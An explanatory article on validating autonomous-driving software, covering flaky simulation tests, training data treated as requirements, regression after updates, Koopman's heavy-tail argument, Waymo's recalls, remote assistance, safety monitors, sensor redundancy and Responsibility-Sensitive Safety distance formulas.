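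Simulation should help, because a computer can start every run from the same state. Some modern planners refine random noise into a path, but researchers can fix the random numbers to repeat a run. Results can still vary between runs with the same setup. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), a paper on software testing, cites a study of CARLA, a simulator for driving research, and reports that one-third of scenarios were potentially "flaky", meaning they may pass or fail with nothing changed. Bugs and the graphics engine were among the causes. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also lists variations in how long a neural network takes to run and delays in messages between parts of the software.

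*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found few remedies beyond discarding flaky tests. It proposes running each test on several simulators and prioritizing the results they agree on. This would remove many false alarms, but it would also give less attention to a real fault that only one simulator is detailed enough to reveal.

Even a perfectly repeatable test may have no single right answer. A car behind a cyclist may safely either wait or pass with a wide gap. Testers therefore need a way to grade the driving instead of comparing it with a stored answer. Waymo has built an automated "critic" that grades safety, obedience to traffic law and comfort, on the road and in simulation. Waymo warns that without a good critic, the driving software risks grading its own performance.

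Waymo derives the driving software, the simulator and the critic that grades drives from the same foundation model. If that model never learned to detect some hazard, the car might hit it, the simulator might leave it out and the critic might give the drive a good grade. The National Academies recommend a separate testing team that specifies and collects its own data. Waymo adapts the model separately for each job, and human engineers examine the most complex cases. Waymo's measures reduce the risk of shared blind spots but don't provide independent data.

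BMW keeps the V model and adds statistics to it. Werling and colleagues accept that no perception system can meet a requirement such as "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres" with certainty. They measure how often each part fails to meet its requirements and use this to calculate how often the whole car will fail. In one example, the car meets a vehicle partly blocking its lane once in 50 hours, and one in ten collisions with such vehicles would be fatal. If the designers allow one death per billion hours from this hazard, the car can fail to react at most once in 2 million encounters.

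Nobody could stage that many encounters on a test track, so the design uses three kinds of sensor and brakes when any two detect the obstacle. In a simplified calculation for pedestrians, Werling and colleagues suppose the three sensors miss zero, one and two people in 1,000 encounters. Combining the results gives an estimated failure rate of about one in 91,000. Establishing that rate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters. Testing the sensors separately takes far fewer encounters, but the estimate depends on the sensors failing independently. Independence is more plausible here than it was for Knight and Leveson's 27 programs because cameras, radar and laser sensors work on different physical principles, but the engineers still have to check for conditions that impair several at once.

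### Training data take the place of requirements

Machine learning is the biggest problem for the V model because the learned part of the system has no written specification. Engineers collect images, label the people in them, and run a training program that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels, so no programmer writes a rule for recognising a pedestrian. Koopman and Wagner concluded that the training data were the requirements in practice, and therefore critical to safety.

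Their paper gave the example of a pedestrian detector whose training data contain no one in a wheelchair. The detector may fail to recognise wheelchair users, although no engineer decided to leave them out. Testing may not reveal the gap, because if the test images come from the same collection, they contain no wheelchairs either, and the detector can still score very well. A reviewer might notice that a written specification mentions only people on foot, but would find it much harder to notice what is missing from a million photographs. Koopman and Widen give a similar example about clothing, in which a system trained on data with too few people in yellow may not recognise a construction worker in yellow who is directing traffic.

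This view is no longer unusual. The National Academies say that the specification of a learned component is a set of training examples, and that it "will always be incomplete". Nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser measurement that a car could encounter. Engineers have to assume that when a case falls between training examples, the network's response will fall between the correct responses to those examples. This is hard to ensure with some learning methods.

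Even with good training examples, a network can overfit, meaning it learns peculiarities of those examples that do not hold elsewhere. Engineers guard against this by keeping some data back for testing. This protection weakens if they repeatedly adjust the system and retest it on the same data, because they gradually fit the system to the test data as well.

Fresh test data will not expose a misleading pattern that appears in both the training and test data. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. It would do well on any test set in which the bears stood in snow. They recommend changing the backgrounds of test images to catch such shortcuts. They also want each learned component to have a detector for unfamiliar inputs. But once engineers have collected examples of something unfamiliar to train the detector,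 they will usually add them to the component's training data, so it is no longer unfamiliar. They cannot check whether the detector will work on future surprises before the car is in use.

Engineers could find such errors more easily if they could read what a network had learned. Koopman and Wagner complained that neural networks lack this property, which they called legibility. Their slides reproduced an experiment in which tiny changes to a picture of a bus made a network stop classifying it as a bus. Researchers have worked on this weakness ever since, but the National Academies report that accuracy on one well-known benchmark of deliberately altered images has not risen much above 70 per cent.

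### Do end-to-end models make this better or worse?

If a driving system built from modules fails to stop for a pedestrian, engineers can at least check whether the perception module detected the pedestrian before they examine the planning module. A pure end-to-end model has no boundary between perception and planning where they could make that check.

In Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Koopman called the end-to-end approach "seductive" but "dangerous for safety". He acknowledged that developers need fewer programmers and no longer pay people to label objects, which eliminates labelling errors. Because the system learns directly from driving, getting the first 90 per cent of the way to a robotaxi service also takes much less work. But Mauricio Muñoz, an engineer at the research centre AI Sweden, told Yoshida that finding the source of an error becomes "just short of impossible".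 He also expects such models to learn more misleading shortcuts than a set of smaller modules would.

Developers disagree about how far to combine the separate parts of a driving system into a single AI model. Mathias Pillin, the technology chief of Bosch's car-parts business, argues for keeping separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning while training them together. Waymo has replaced many small modules with fewer, larger models but rejects a single "black box". In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, warned that even the best AI models hallucinate. Waymo uses a separate onboard system to check each path before the car follows it.

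Waymo's model produces a list of objects and a description of the road that both engineers and the checking system can inspect. This partly answers Koopman's objection, because he wanted a middle layer where people could "wiretap" the process. But Waymo also passes learned embeddings between the parts of the model, which are strings of numbers to which no engineer has assigned a meaning. These also influence the driving, so an inspector could find a pedestrian correctly listed and still not know why the car failed to slow down.

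### What the new standard for AI adds

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026). The paper finds the fullest guidance in ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, but concludes that the existing standards together do not cover all the weaknesses of these networks.

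ISO/PAS 8800 keeps the V model and extends it to data. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that developers must link each safety requirement for the AI to a requirement for its training data, and be able to trace the link in both directions. A requirement to detect wheelchair users would then lead to a requirement for images of them, and a reviewer could see if the images were missing. This fixes the problem in Koopman and Wagner's example once someone has thought of wheelchairs, but it helps less with hazards that nobody has thought of.

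The requirements can also be statistical. Abbaspour and colleagues sketch some for a component that checks whether a car is still inside its operational design domain. The component must be right at least 99 per cent of the time in normal conditions, and its accuracy may not differ by more than 2 per cent between cities, suburbs and the countryside. Testers can check figures like these, so the right side of the V again has requirements to test against.

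Werling and colleagues object that the standard does not explain where such figures should come from. It assumes that engineers have already turned a goal for the whole car, such as a maximum rate of deaths, into an error limit for each component. They say the other standards do not show how to do that for Level 3 and above either. The problem is smaller in simpler systems. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to software that estimates a battery's charge, and judged the two sufficient for a system without complex sensors, whereas a robotaxi has dozens of such sensors.

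### What has to be tested again after a change?

Suppose the developer discovers that the training data lacks wheelchairs, adds a few thousand images of them and retrains the detector. In conventional software, a programmer can often confine a repair to one module and show that the rest is unchanged. Retraining can change numbers throughout the network, so the new detector may recognise wheelchairs but miss some cyclists that the old one detected. Koopman and Wagner therefore warned that even a small correction to the data could require the developer to revalidate the whole system.

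In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how much an update can disturb a planner's driving. They took two learned planners, programs that choose a car's path from a description of the objects around it, and treated each as the version already in service. They trained the planners further on seven batches of recorded real-world driving, using several methods, and tested them in simulation. To pass a scenario, the simulated car had to avoid causing a collision, stay on the drivable road, travel in the right direction and make reasonable progress.

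One planner passed 48 of 56 scenarios before the update. The researchers left its original network unchanged and trained only small added modules, with about 0.6 per cent of the parameters. The updated planner failed 28 of the scenarios it had passed before and passed only 2 it had failed. Most of the decline came with the last batch. With the same batches in reverse order, the planner's average driving score ended only slightly below its starting value.

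Mixing in stored examples from earlier batches nearly eliminated the loss. With that method, the planner failed one scenario it had previously passed and newly passed two others. But none of the update methods in the main experiment measurably improved on the planner already in service.

The experiment supports Koopman and Wagner's warning that engineers cannot judge the effect of an update by how little they changed. It does not show that robotaxi updates go this badly, because these were research planners learning from one batch of data at a time, and a company can train on all its data together. When Li and colleagues did so, they recovered much of the loss, though the result still did not beat the original.

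It also shows how a simpler retest can mislead. The researchers compared the other planner's planned paths with those human drivers had taken. By that measure, the updated version looked better than the original in 6 of 12 runs. When they let the planner control a simulated car, the updated version scored worse in all 12.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to reapprove any modified AI system before it returns to service. Waymo describes such a cycle, in which its critic flags poor driving, engineers create better examples and retrain the software, and the simulator tests the result. The new version goes onto the road only after the company's safety process finds no unreasonable risk. Waymo's critic examines tens of billions of simulated miles, so repeating a large set of tests is far more practical than it was in 2016. However, retraining can also change which differences between simulation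 and reality matter. A simulator with crude reflections may be good enough for testing one version of the software but give misleading results for the next.

Koopman told Yoshida that a Waymo car rebuilt around end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle", and that any claim that the old safety data still applied would be "really suspect". He did not know whether Waymo was making this change, and the company said pure end-to-end models were not enough.

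Researchers have proposed ways to limit the retesting. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends analysing the effects of each change, then running selected tests for minor changes and a new evaluation when core behaviour changes. With a learned system, it is hard to tell which kind of change has occurred. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) tries to solve this mathematically by calculating how far the network's internal numbers can move while a certified property still holds, and keeping every update within that region. But if the region is too small, the network can hardly learn anything new.

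*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) proposes measuring what partial retesting would miss. Researchers would make controlled changes to a driving system, then run both selected tests and a full revalidation. They would compare the physical testing saved by running only the selected tests with the serious errors those tests missed.

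## Why do rare events matter so much?

Engineers can test a car only in situations they have thought of, however carefully they retest it after an update. In 2018 Koopman argued that the situations nobody had thought of could keep driverless cars from becoming safe enough, even if developers fixed every failure they saw. He called this limit the heavy tail safety ceiling.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, very many kinds of extremely rare event together make up much of the total risk. In his June 2018 blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman warned that such a distribution could defeat a "drive/fail/fix" process, which he and Wagner had earlier called a bug hunt. The process works well when a car keeps failing in the same few ways, but with a heavy tail almost every failure may be new.

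### Two fleets that fail equally often

Suppose there are two fleets of test cars. Fleet A faces 1,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per million miles, while Fleet B faces a million kinds, each occurring once per billion miles. Both fleets meet one surprise per 1,000 miles, so their failure rates look identical. Each fleet then drives 10 million miles, and its engineers permanently fix every kind of surprise it meets.

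| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises met in 10 million miles | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Kinds met at least once | Practically all 1,000 | About 9,950 of 1,000,000 |
| Surprises after the fixes | One per 22 million miles | One per 1,010 miles |

The last row uses the formula from the zero-death calculation, with λ as the rate per mile at which each kind turns up. If there are K such kinds and engineers fix all those that appear, the remaining rate of surprises is

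R(n) = K × λ × e^(−λn)

For fleet A, λn is 10, so each kind has about one chance in 22,000 of not having appeared yet. For fleet B, λn is 0.01, and 99 per cent of the kinds have yet to appear. Fleet B's engineers have made ten times as many repairs as fleet A's but have improved their cars by only 1 per cent. They would need 693 million miles to halve the original rate.

The engineers can tell which fleet they have by checking how often surprises repeat. In fleet A, they have seen nearly every surprise before. In fleet B, about 9,900 kinds of surprise have occurred exactly once. Dividing the number of these kinds by the miles driven gives one new surprise per 1,010 miles, which is the rate that remains after the fixes. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

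Koopman's own version uses longer distances and has the same result. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, he compared 100 kinds of surprise with 100,000 kinds over a billion miles of testing. With 100,000 kinds, the fixes lengthened the average distance between surprises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. He put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide that introduced the idea. The argument depends on the distribution having a heavy tail, because the cycle of driving and fixing succeeds for fleet A.

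Simulation does not remove the problem. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) apply the "pesticide paradox" from software testing, which holds that a program that has passed a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find. Billions of simulated miles will reveal fleet B's remaining surprises only if someone has put them into the simulator.

Familiar things can combine to produce a million kinds of surprise. Koopman gives an example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and then go. But if a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. The training data will include plenty of pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but perhaps not this combination. A hundred familiar things can form 161,700 combinations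 of three and 3.9 million of four. Most will not matter to a driver, but nobody can check them all to find the ones that do.

### The curse of rarity

Rare events are also hard to learn from, even when engineers know what they are looking for. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, University of Michigan researchers Liu and Feng (2022) traced this to the way neural networks learn. At each step, the training program estimates from a batch of examples how to adjust the network. Ordinary driving contains almost no information about how to avoid a crash, but it still adds random noise to the estimate.

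Suppose one example in a million is informative. Under Liu and Feng's assumptions, the variance of the estimate is at least a million times what it would be if the program could ignore the ordinary examples, so the developer would need about a million times as much data for an equally precise estimate.

Liu and Feng distinguish this problem from the older "curse of dimensionality", in which the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of features needed to describe them. Deep learning has coped with the enormous number of possibilities in the board game Go, but Liu and Feng argue that driving is harder because it combines the two curses. Standard statistical shortcuts for studying rare events work poorly when a situation has many features, and deep learning works poorly when informative examples are scarce.

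Even fleet A would face the curse of rarity. A child running out from between parked cars is a well-known danger, but a fleet may drive a long way before it records enough cases to learn from. Its engineers can deliberately collect or simulate more. They need near misses as well as crashes, because the network also has to learn from successful escapes. Koopman's heavy tail is harder to deal with, since engineers cannot collect extra examples of something they have not thought of.

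### Why a larger fleet has stranger problems

Koopman expects each tenfold increase in fleet size to turn a new set of rare events into regular problems. He described the stages in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, an essay that appears to date from mid-2025, when Waymo had roughly 1,000 cars. The last column of the table below adds an estimate that assumes each car drives about 1,340 miles a week, as Waymo's did in November 2026.

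| Cars | What Koopman expects the company to be dealing with | How often a once-per-100-million-mile event happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Getting down the road without hitting things | Every 144 years |
| 100 | Clogged streets, unsafe drop-offs, wet concrete, collisions with cyclists and towed vehicles | Every 14 years |
| 1,000 | Frequent unfamiliar situations that people muddle through | Every 17 months |
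| 1,000,000 | One-in-a-million situations as a matter of routine | Twice a day |

The risk per mile is the same in every row, so a passenger is no worse off in the larger fleet. But other people have to deal with the failures. Koopman describes a Waymo car, carrying a passenger, that could not handle a road closure caused by a grass fire in the San Francisco Bay Area. A police officer had to get in and move it. Koopman doubts that the police, who can do this for one car now and then, will put up with it from a fleet of a million.

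A larger fleet would also meet new kinds of surprise sooner. A million cars would drive 1.3 billion miles a week, and if their surprises were distributed like fleet B's, they would meet about three-quarters of all the kinds in the first week. So the ceiling need not be permanent. But the cars would have 1.3 million surprises on public roads that week, and some of those would hurt people before engineers could fix anything.

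### Stopped school buses

Waymo's recalls since 2025 provide real failures to compare with the argument. Waymo owns its cars, so a recall usually means changing the software and reporting the defect to NHTSA.

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, so this situation was foreseeable. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, some cars stopped for a bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this between 25 September and 14 November.

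Waymo updated 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, and that it refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

Another Waymo car passed a stopped bus in Austin in January 2026, and Talk1370, an Austin radio station, reported a further case on 25 March. On 6 November NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to find out whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

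The fix was clearly incomplete, but it may have helped even though most of the incidents happened after the update. Waymo replaced the faulty release after only about two months of wide use, while NHTSA could count later incidents over a much longer period. Waymo also says it has received no school bus citations since March, as St-Pierre (2026) reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

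### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. The car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove in. Waymo described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), saying that on faster roads its cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop.

This was foreseeable too. Koopman and Wagner had put floods on their list of requirements ten years earlier, and Koopman's essay on scaling mentioned road flooding as a problem robotaxis already had.

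Waymo responded the same day by changing its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. That reduced the danger but did not change what a car would do if it reached deep water. When Waymo filed the recall of 3,791 cars in May, it was still developing a permanent remedy.

### Closed freeway lanes and a police roadblock

Roadworks are a common freeway hazard, but Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into them in 2026, even after two rounds of restrictions and a recall. The spring events in the table below come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The main accounts of the autumn events are Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

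| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and resumed service on 25 June |
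| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents. On 5 November three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 | Waymo updated the software on 6 November |
| 6 November | A car tried to get round highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 | Video of the attempt spread on social media |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then left freeways nationwide |

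The June software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one, but it did not fix the problem. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the US 101 incident had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", as ABC News reported in *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, describes the update of 6 November as an attempt to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three cars entered such lanes three days later.

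On 19 November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars over events involving closed freeway lanes. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events. It kept the cars off freeways while it worked on a remedy.

Waymo filed a second recall that day, over intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to the recall. A Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Hand-directed traffic and blocked views are each foreseeable, but together they are the kind of combination Koopman worries about. Waymo completed this fix on 6 November, too recently to tell whether it will last.

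### Were these failures really from the heavy tail?

School buses, floods and roadworks are known events. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed at the same things, which looks more like fleet A than fleet B. The worked example assumes that engineers can permanently fix any surprise they have met, and these incidents are more direct evidence against that assumption than for the heavy tail.

Koopman now makes this point himself in a 2026 essay. He argues that developers cannot solve edge cases simply by training on them, because there are practically infinitely many and the training meant to fix one may not work. He cites a *Wired* report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes unwanted behavior hard to remove, though he calls this speculation. Waymo traced the original school bus fault to a different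 cause, a conflict between an old feature and a new method of prediction.

He also defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. He says any mistake by the car is by definition an edge case, unless the equipment is defective. That is a useful warning against excusing a failure because it is rare. But it also means that no driving mistake could count as evidence against his explanation, so the definition can't help decide whether the real distribution has a heavy tail.

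The incidents fit the heavy tail better if "roadworks" is too broad a label. The Phoenix cars missed signs on a ramp, and the Bay Area cars drove between cones, in some cases because they were giving priority to avoiding something else. A person sees all of these as closed roads. If the software has to learn each version separately, roadworks may include thousands of situations that are new to it.

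### Asking a person for help

Operators rely on remote assistance when a car cannot resolve a situation. Koopman argues that, except in very restricted conditions, robotaxis are not currently viable without it. People facing a situation they have never seen before can often reason from general knowledge, or at least notice that something feels wrong and slow down. A remote assistant gives the car access to this ability.

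The January incident in Austin shows how the process works and can fail. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car stopped for the bus and sent an assistant in Novi, Michigan, a prompt to confirm whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, so human drivers at the scene made the same mistake.

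Koopman lists four things that have to go right. The car must recognise that it needs help, which is difficult because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Some of the cars that entered roadworks in May had not recognised the construction zone, so nothing prompted them to request help. The assistant must also understand the scene, which may require looking back at earlier video, because a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile behind the car will not appear in the live view.

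The assistant also needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Koopman estimates that understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds. A car at 65 miles per hour travels more than a third of a mile in 20 seconds, so on a freeway it has to slow down or stop safely before the answer can help. Lastly, the assistant must not make a mistake that the car cannot catch. In Austin, the car asked for help because it was unsure about the signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

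Koopman complains that company chiefs describe remote assistance as optional advice, like phoning a friend. Technically they have a point, because the car still steers and brakes itself. But Waymo's remedy for the spring freeway incidents included making assistants better able to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Assistants also help after crashes. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, an assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

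Large fleets create a further difficulty because many cars may need help at once. Suppose a company has 5,000 cars on the road, each car asks for help every two hours, and an assistant takes a minute to handle each request. On average 42 assistants will be busy, so a staff of 60 seems sufficient. If a power cut then puts out the traffic lights in one city and 1,000 cars ask for help at the same moment, the last of them will wait about 17 minutes, even if no other car needs help. Koopman wants companies to plan in advance for such surges, and for hurricanes and earthquakes. More assistants would shorten the wait, but the company would have to pay them on ordinary days too.

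California adopted rules in April 2026 that set new standards for remote staff, Sierra Daily News reported. The rules also require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. A fast answer helps a firefighter whose way is blocked, but it doesn't help when a car fails to detect that it needs assistance.

### Can a car cope with something it has never met?

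The heavy tail argument is weaker if a car can generalise, meaning that it responds sensibly to new situations because they resemble ones it has learned. The length of the tail therefore depends on the car as well as the world. Suppose that every fix in fleet B also covers 99 related surprises. The million kinds of surprise then behave like 10,000 groups, each turning up once per 10 million miles. After 10 million miles, the fleet has met 63 per cent of the groups, and surprises have fallen from one per 1,000 miles to one per 2,700. If every fix covers 999 related surprises, fleet B behaves like fleet A, and driving and fixing will work.

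Some evidence suggests that robotaxis do generalise. Waymo, for example, uses Gemini's general knowledge to respond to a burning vehicle. More importantly, a car can avoid hitting an object without knowing what it is. Waymo told NHTSA that its collision-avoidance sensors remained fully functional while its cars were illegally passing school buses, and that none of those cases ended in a collision. Waymo also says that its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which would be hard to achieve if unfamiliar situations usually led to serious crashes.

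However, the harmless outcomes are weak evidence about any one hazard. Eleven closed-lane incidents without a collision are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true collision risk as high as 24 per cent per incident. A car that is good at avoiding obstacles may still frighten road workers or force a police officer to jump out of the way. As Koopman puts it, "Getting lucky doesn't scale." Waymo's fixes also seem to have covered too few related cases, because cars that had received the June software were driving into closed freeway lanes again in October.

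Developers may be able to make each fix cover more situations by using artificial training data. An engineer could have a generative model turn one recorded lane closure into thousands of variations, with different cones, signs, lighting and traffic. Koopman expects this to help with unusual combinations of familiar things but doubts it will be enough, since such models also learn from the statistics of existing data.

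Koopman writes that developers must catch enough edge cases for the public to accept the risk from the rest. He thinks this is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. That forecast could be tested with data on how often failures are new, how often they repeat after a fix and how both rates change as the fleet grows. For now, the public cannot even see how many school bus incidents NHTSA has counted, as Bot Mutiny noted in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

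## Which designs and deployment steps make validation easier?

In 2016 Koopman and Wagner recommended three ways to reduce what developers must prove: using a simple monitor to check the complex software, deploying the cars in easy conditions first, and breaking parts of the system on purpose to test whether its protections work.

### A simple monitor for complex software

In a monitor/actuator pair, the "actuator" is the software that drives, including the learned parts that are hardest to specify. The monitor checks each command against a safety envelope, a set of limits the car must stay within, and shuts down the driving function if a command would break them.

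Driving software could mistake a line of tar for a lane marking and plan a path across the centre line. The vehicle would then drift towards oncoming traffic, a hazard that rated ASIL D with nobody at the wheel.

1. The driving software sends the monitor its planned path for the next few seconds.
2. The monitor compares the path with the edges of the lane and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles.
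3. It calculates that the car would enter the oncoming lane in front of another vehicle, which is outside the envelope.
4. It blocks the command before it reaches the steering and disconnects the driving software.

The monitor's rules don't depend on why the software chose that path or which path would have been best, so they can be short enough for engineers to write down and test with the V model. Engineers can then develop the monitor to a high ASIL and the driving software to a lower one, because a dangerous command causes harm only if the monitor fails too. The monitor also needs regular self-tests, because if it stopped working unnoticed, the car would seem to drive normally with nothing checking the driving software.

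### Why shutting down is not enough

After step 4, nothing is steering the car. That is acceptable for cruise control, because the driver takes over. But a driverless car at 65 mph travels 29 metres a second and would soon leave its lane on a bend, so it has to be fail-operational, meaning it can keep working safely after a component fails.

Koopman and Wagner's solution was a second channel that takes over when the first shuts down. This backup only has to complete a short "failover mission", such as slowing down and stopping on the shoulder, rather than finish the trip.

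A short failover mission greatly reduces the reliability the backup needs. Suppose the main channel shuts down once in 1,000 hours and the backup fails once in 10,000 hours of use, which is far too often for a car that drives all day. If the failover mission lasts 30 seconds, the backup has about a 1 in 1.2 million chance of failing during it. The car would then lose both channels about once in 1.2 billion hours, which meets Koopman and Wagner's target of one failure per billion hours.

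The calculation assumes that the backup works when the mission begins and that whatever stopped the main channel has not also disabled the backup. A dead battery could stop both, so Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, fits two. According to the trade site EVMagz, its vehicle can still pull over, turn on its hazard lights and open its doors if a battery or power converter fails. It also has redundant steering and brakes.

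### A monitor depends on what it can detect

Most failures in road tests come from the limits of a system that is working as built. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of supervised tests in which the automated driving had to disengage. It attributed 69 per cent of the cases to these limits, called "functional insufficiencies", such as failing to recognise a partly hidden pedestrian, and only 14 per cent to faults.

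In the simplest design, the monitor checks the planned path against the driving software's own list of objects, so it can catch planning errors but not perception errors. If the list omits a pedestrian, the planner may choose a path that hits her, and the monitor will approve it.

Engineers can give the monitor its own perception system, but then it will sometimes brake for things that are not there. If it did so once every 10,000 miles, a fleet driving Waymo's 6 million miles a week would make 600 needless emergency stops a week. Such stops can hurt people. In March 2025 Zoox filed a recall because its software might wrongly anticipate a collision and brake too hard, which raised the risk of a rear-end crash. NHTSA counted four collisions that Zoox's vehicles had contributed to, three of which involved injuries. All four involved vulnerable road users, a category that includes pedestrians,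 cyclists and motorcyclists.

The monitor could also compare the two perception systems and react whenever they disagree. This would reveal some problems before they became dangerous, but it would stop the car even more often, because the systems would constantly disagree about harmless details. A disagreement also doesn't show which system is wrong. Hanselaar and colleagues propose running several different driving channels that check one another, with a method for choosing between them. In their simulations, this was at least as safe as the alternatives and let the car continue its journey more often.

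### When two channels fail together

Using two separate perception systems helps only if they miss different things. If each misses one object in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same object in one case out of 100 million.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of each system's misses have a shared cause, such as dense fog. With p as the miss rate of each system and β as the shared fraction, the chance that both miss an object is

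βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first part is one in a million and the second is about one in 102 million, which add up to roughly one in 990,000. A shared cause behind only 1 per cent of the misses has made the pair about 100 times more likely to miss.

Weather is one shared cause, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes others inside the car. A software fault can freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines it. A calibration fault can shift the position of everything a sensor detects while the sensor still appears to work normally.

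Showing that two systems fail independently can take as much testing as independence was supposed to save. By the 3/r rule, engineers can confirm a miss rate of one in 10,000 with 30,000 successful encounters per system. But to claim one joint miss in 100 million, they also have to show that the systems share no more than about 0.01 per cent of misses. That requires about 30,000 misses by one system, none of them shared by the other. Collecting those misses would take 300 million encounters, the same number needed to test the complete pair directly. Engineers therefore have to argue for independence mainly from the design, such as BMW's use of three kinds of sensor.

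Different designs may still share weaknesses. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* (2021) reports experiments with neural networks on simple classification tasks. The networks' errors remained correlated even when the researchers trained them to behave independently or gave them different simulated sensors. These were toy problems, so the correlation in a real car could be larger or smaller. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) treats testing channels separately as a valid way to save effort only if engineers verify independence or use a statistical model that allows for shared errors.

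Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, relied heavily on independence in its early safety argument. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, aimed for one death per billion hours and proposed to validate the sensing with only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. Two independent systems that each fail once in 32,000 hours would fail together about once in a billion hours. If 1 per cent of the failures were shared, however, both would fail together about once in 3.2 million hours, 300 times too often.

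### A safety envelope written as equations

The same paper proposed a safety envelope called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which is meant to guarantee that a car never causes a crash and that it allows for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. RSS cannot guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in by traffic cannot stop other cars from hitting it.

One RSS rule is to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop in time if it brakes abruptly. The minimum distance is

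d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the following car and u is the speed of the car in front. The follower takes time ρ to respond and may accelerate at rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph). The follower takes half a second to respond, during which it may accelerate at 0.3 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It can then brake at 0.6 g, while the car in front can brake at 1 g. The follower covers 12.9 metres before braking and 59.5 metres while braking, and the car in front needs 31.9 metres to stop. The safe gap is therefore 40.5 metres.

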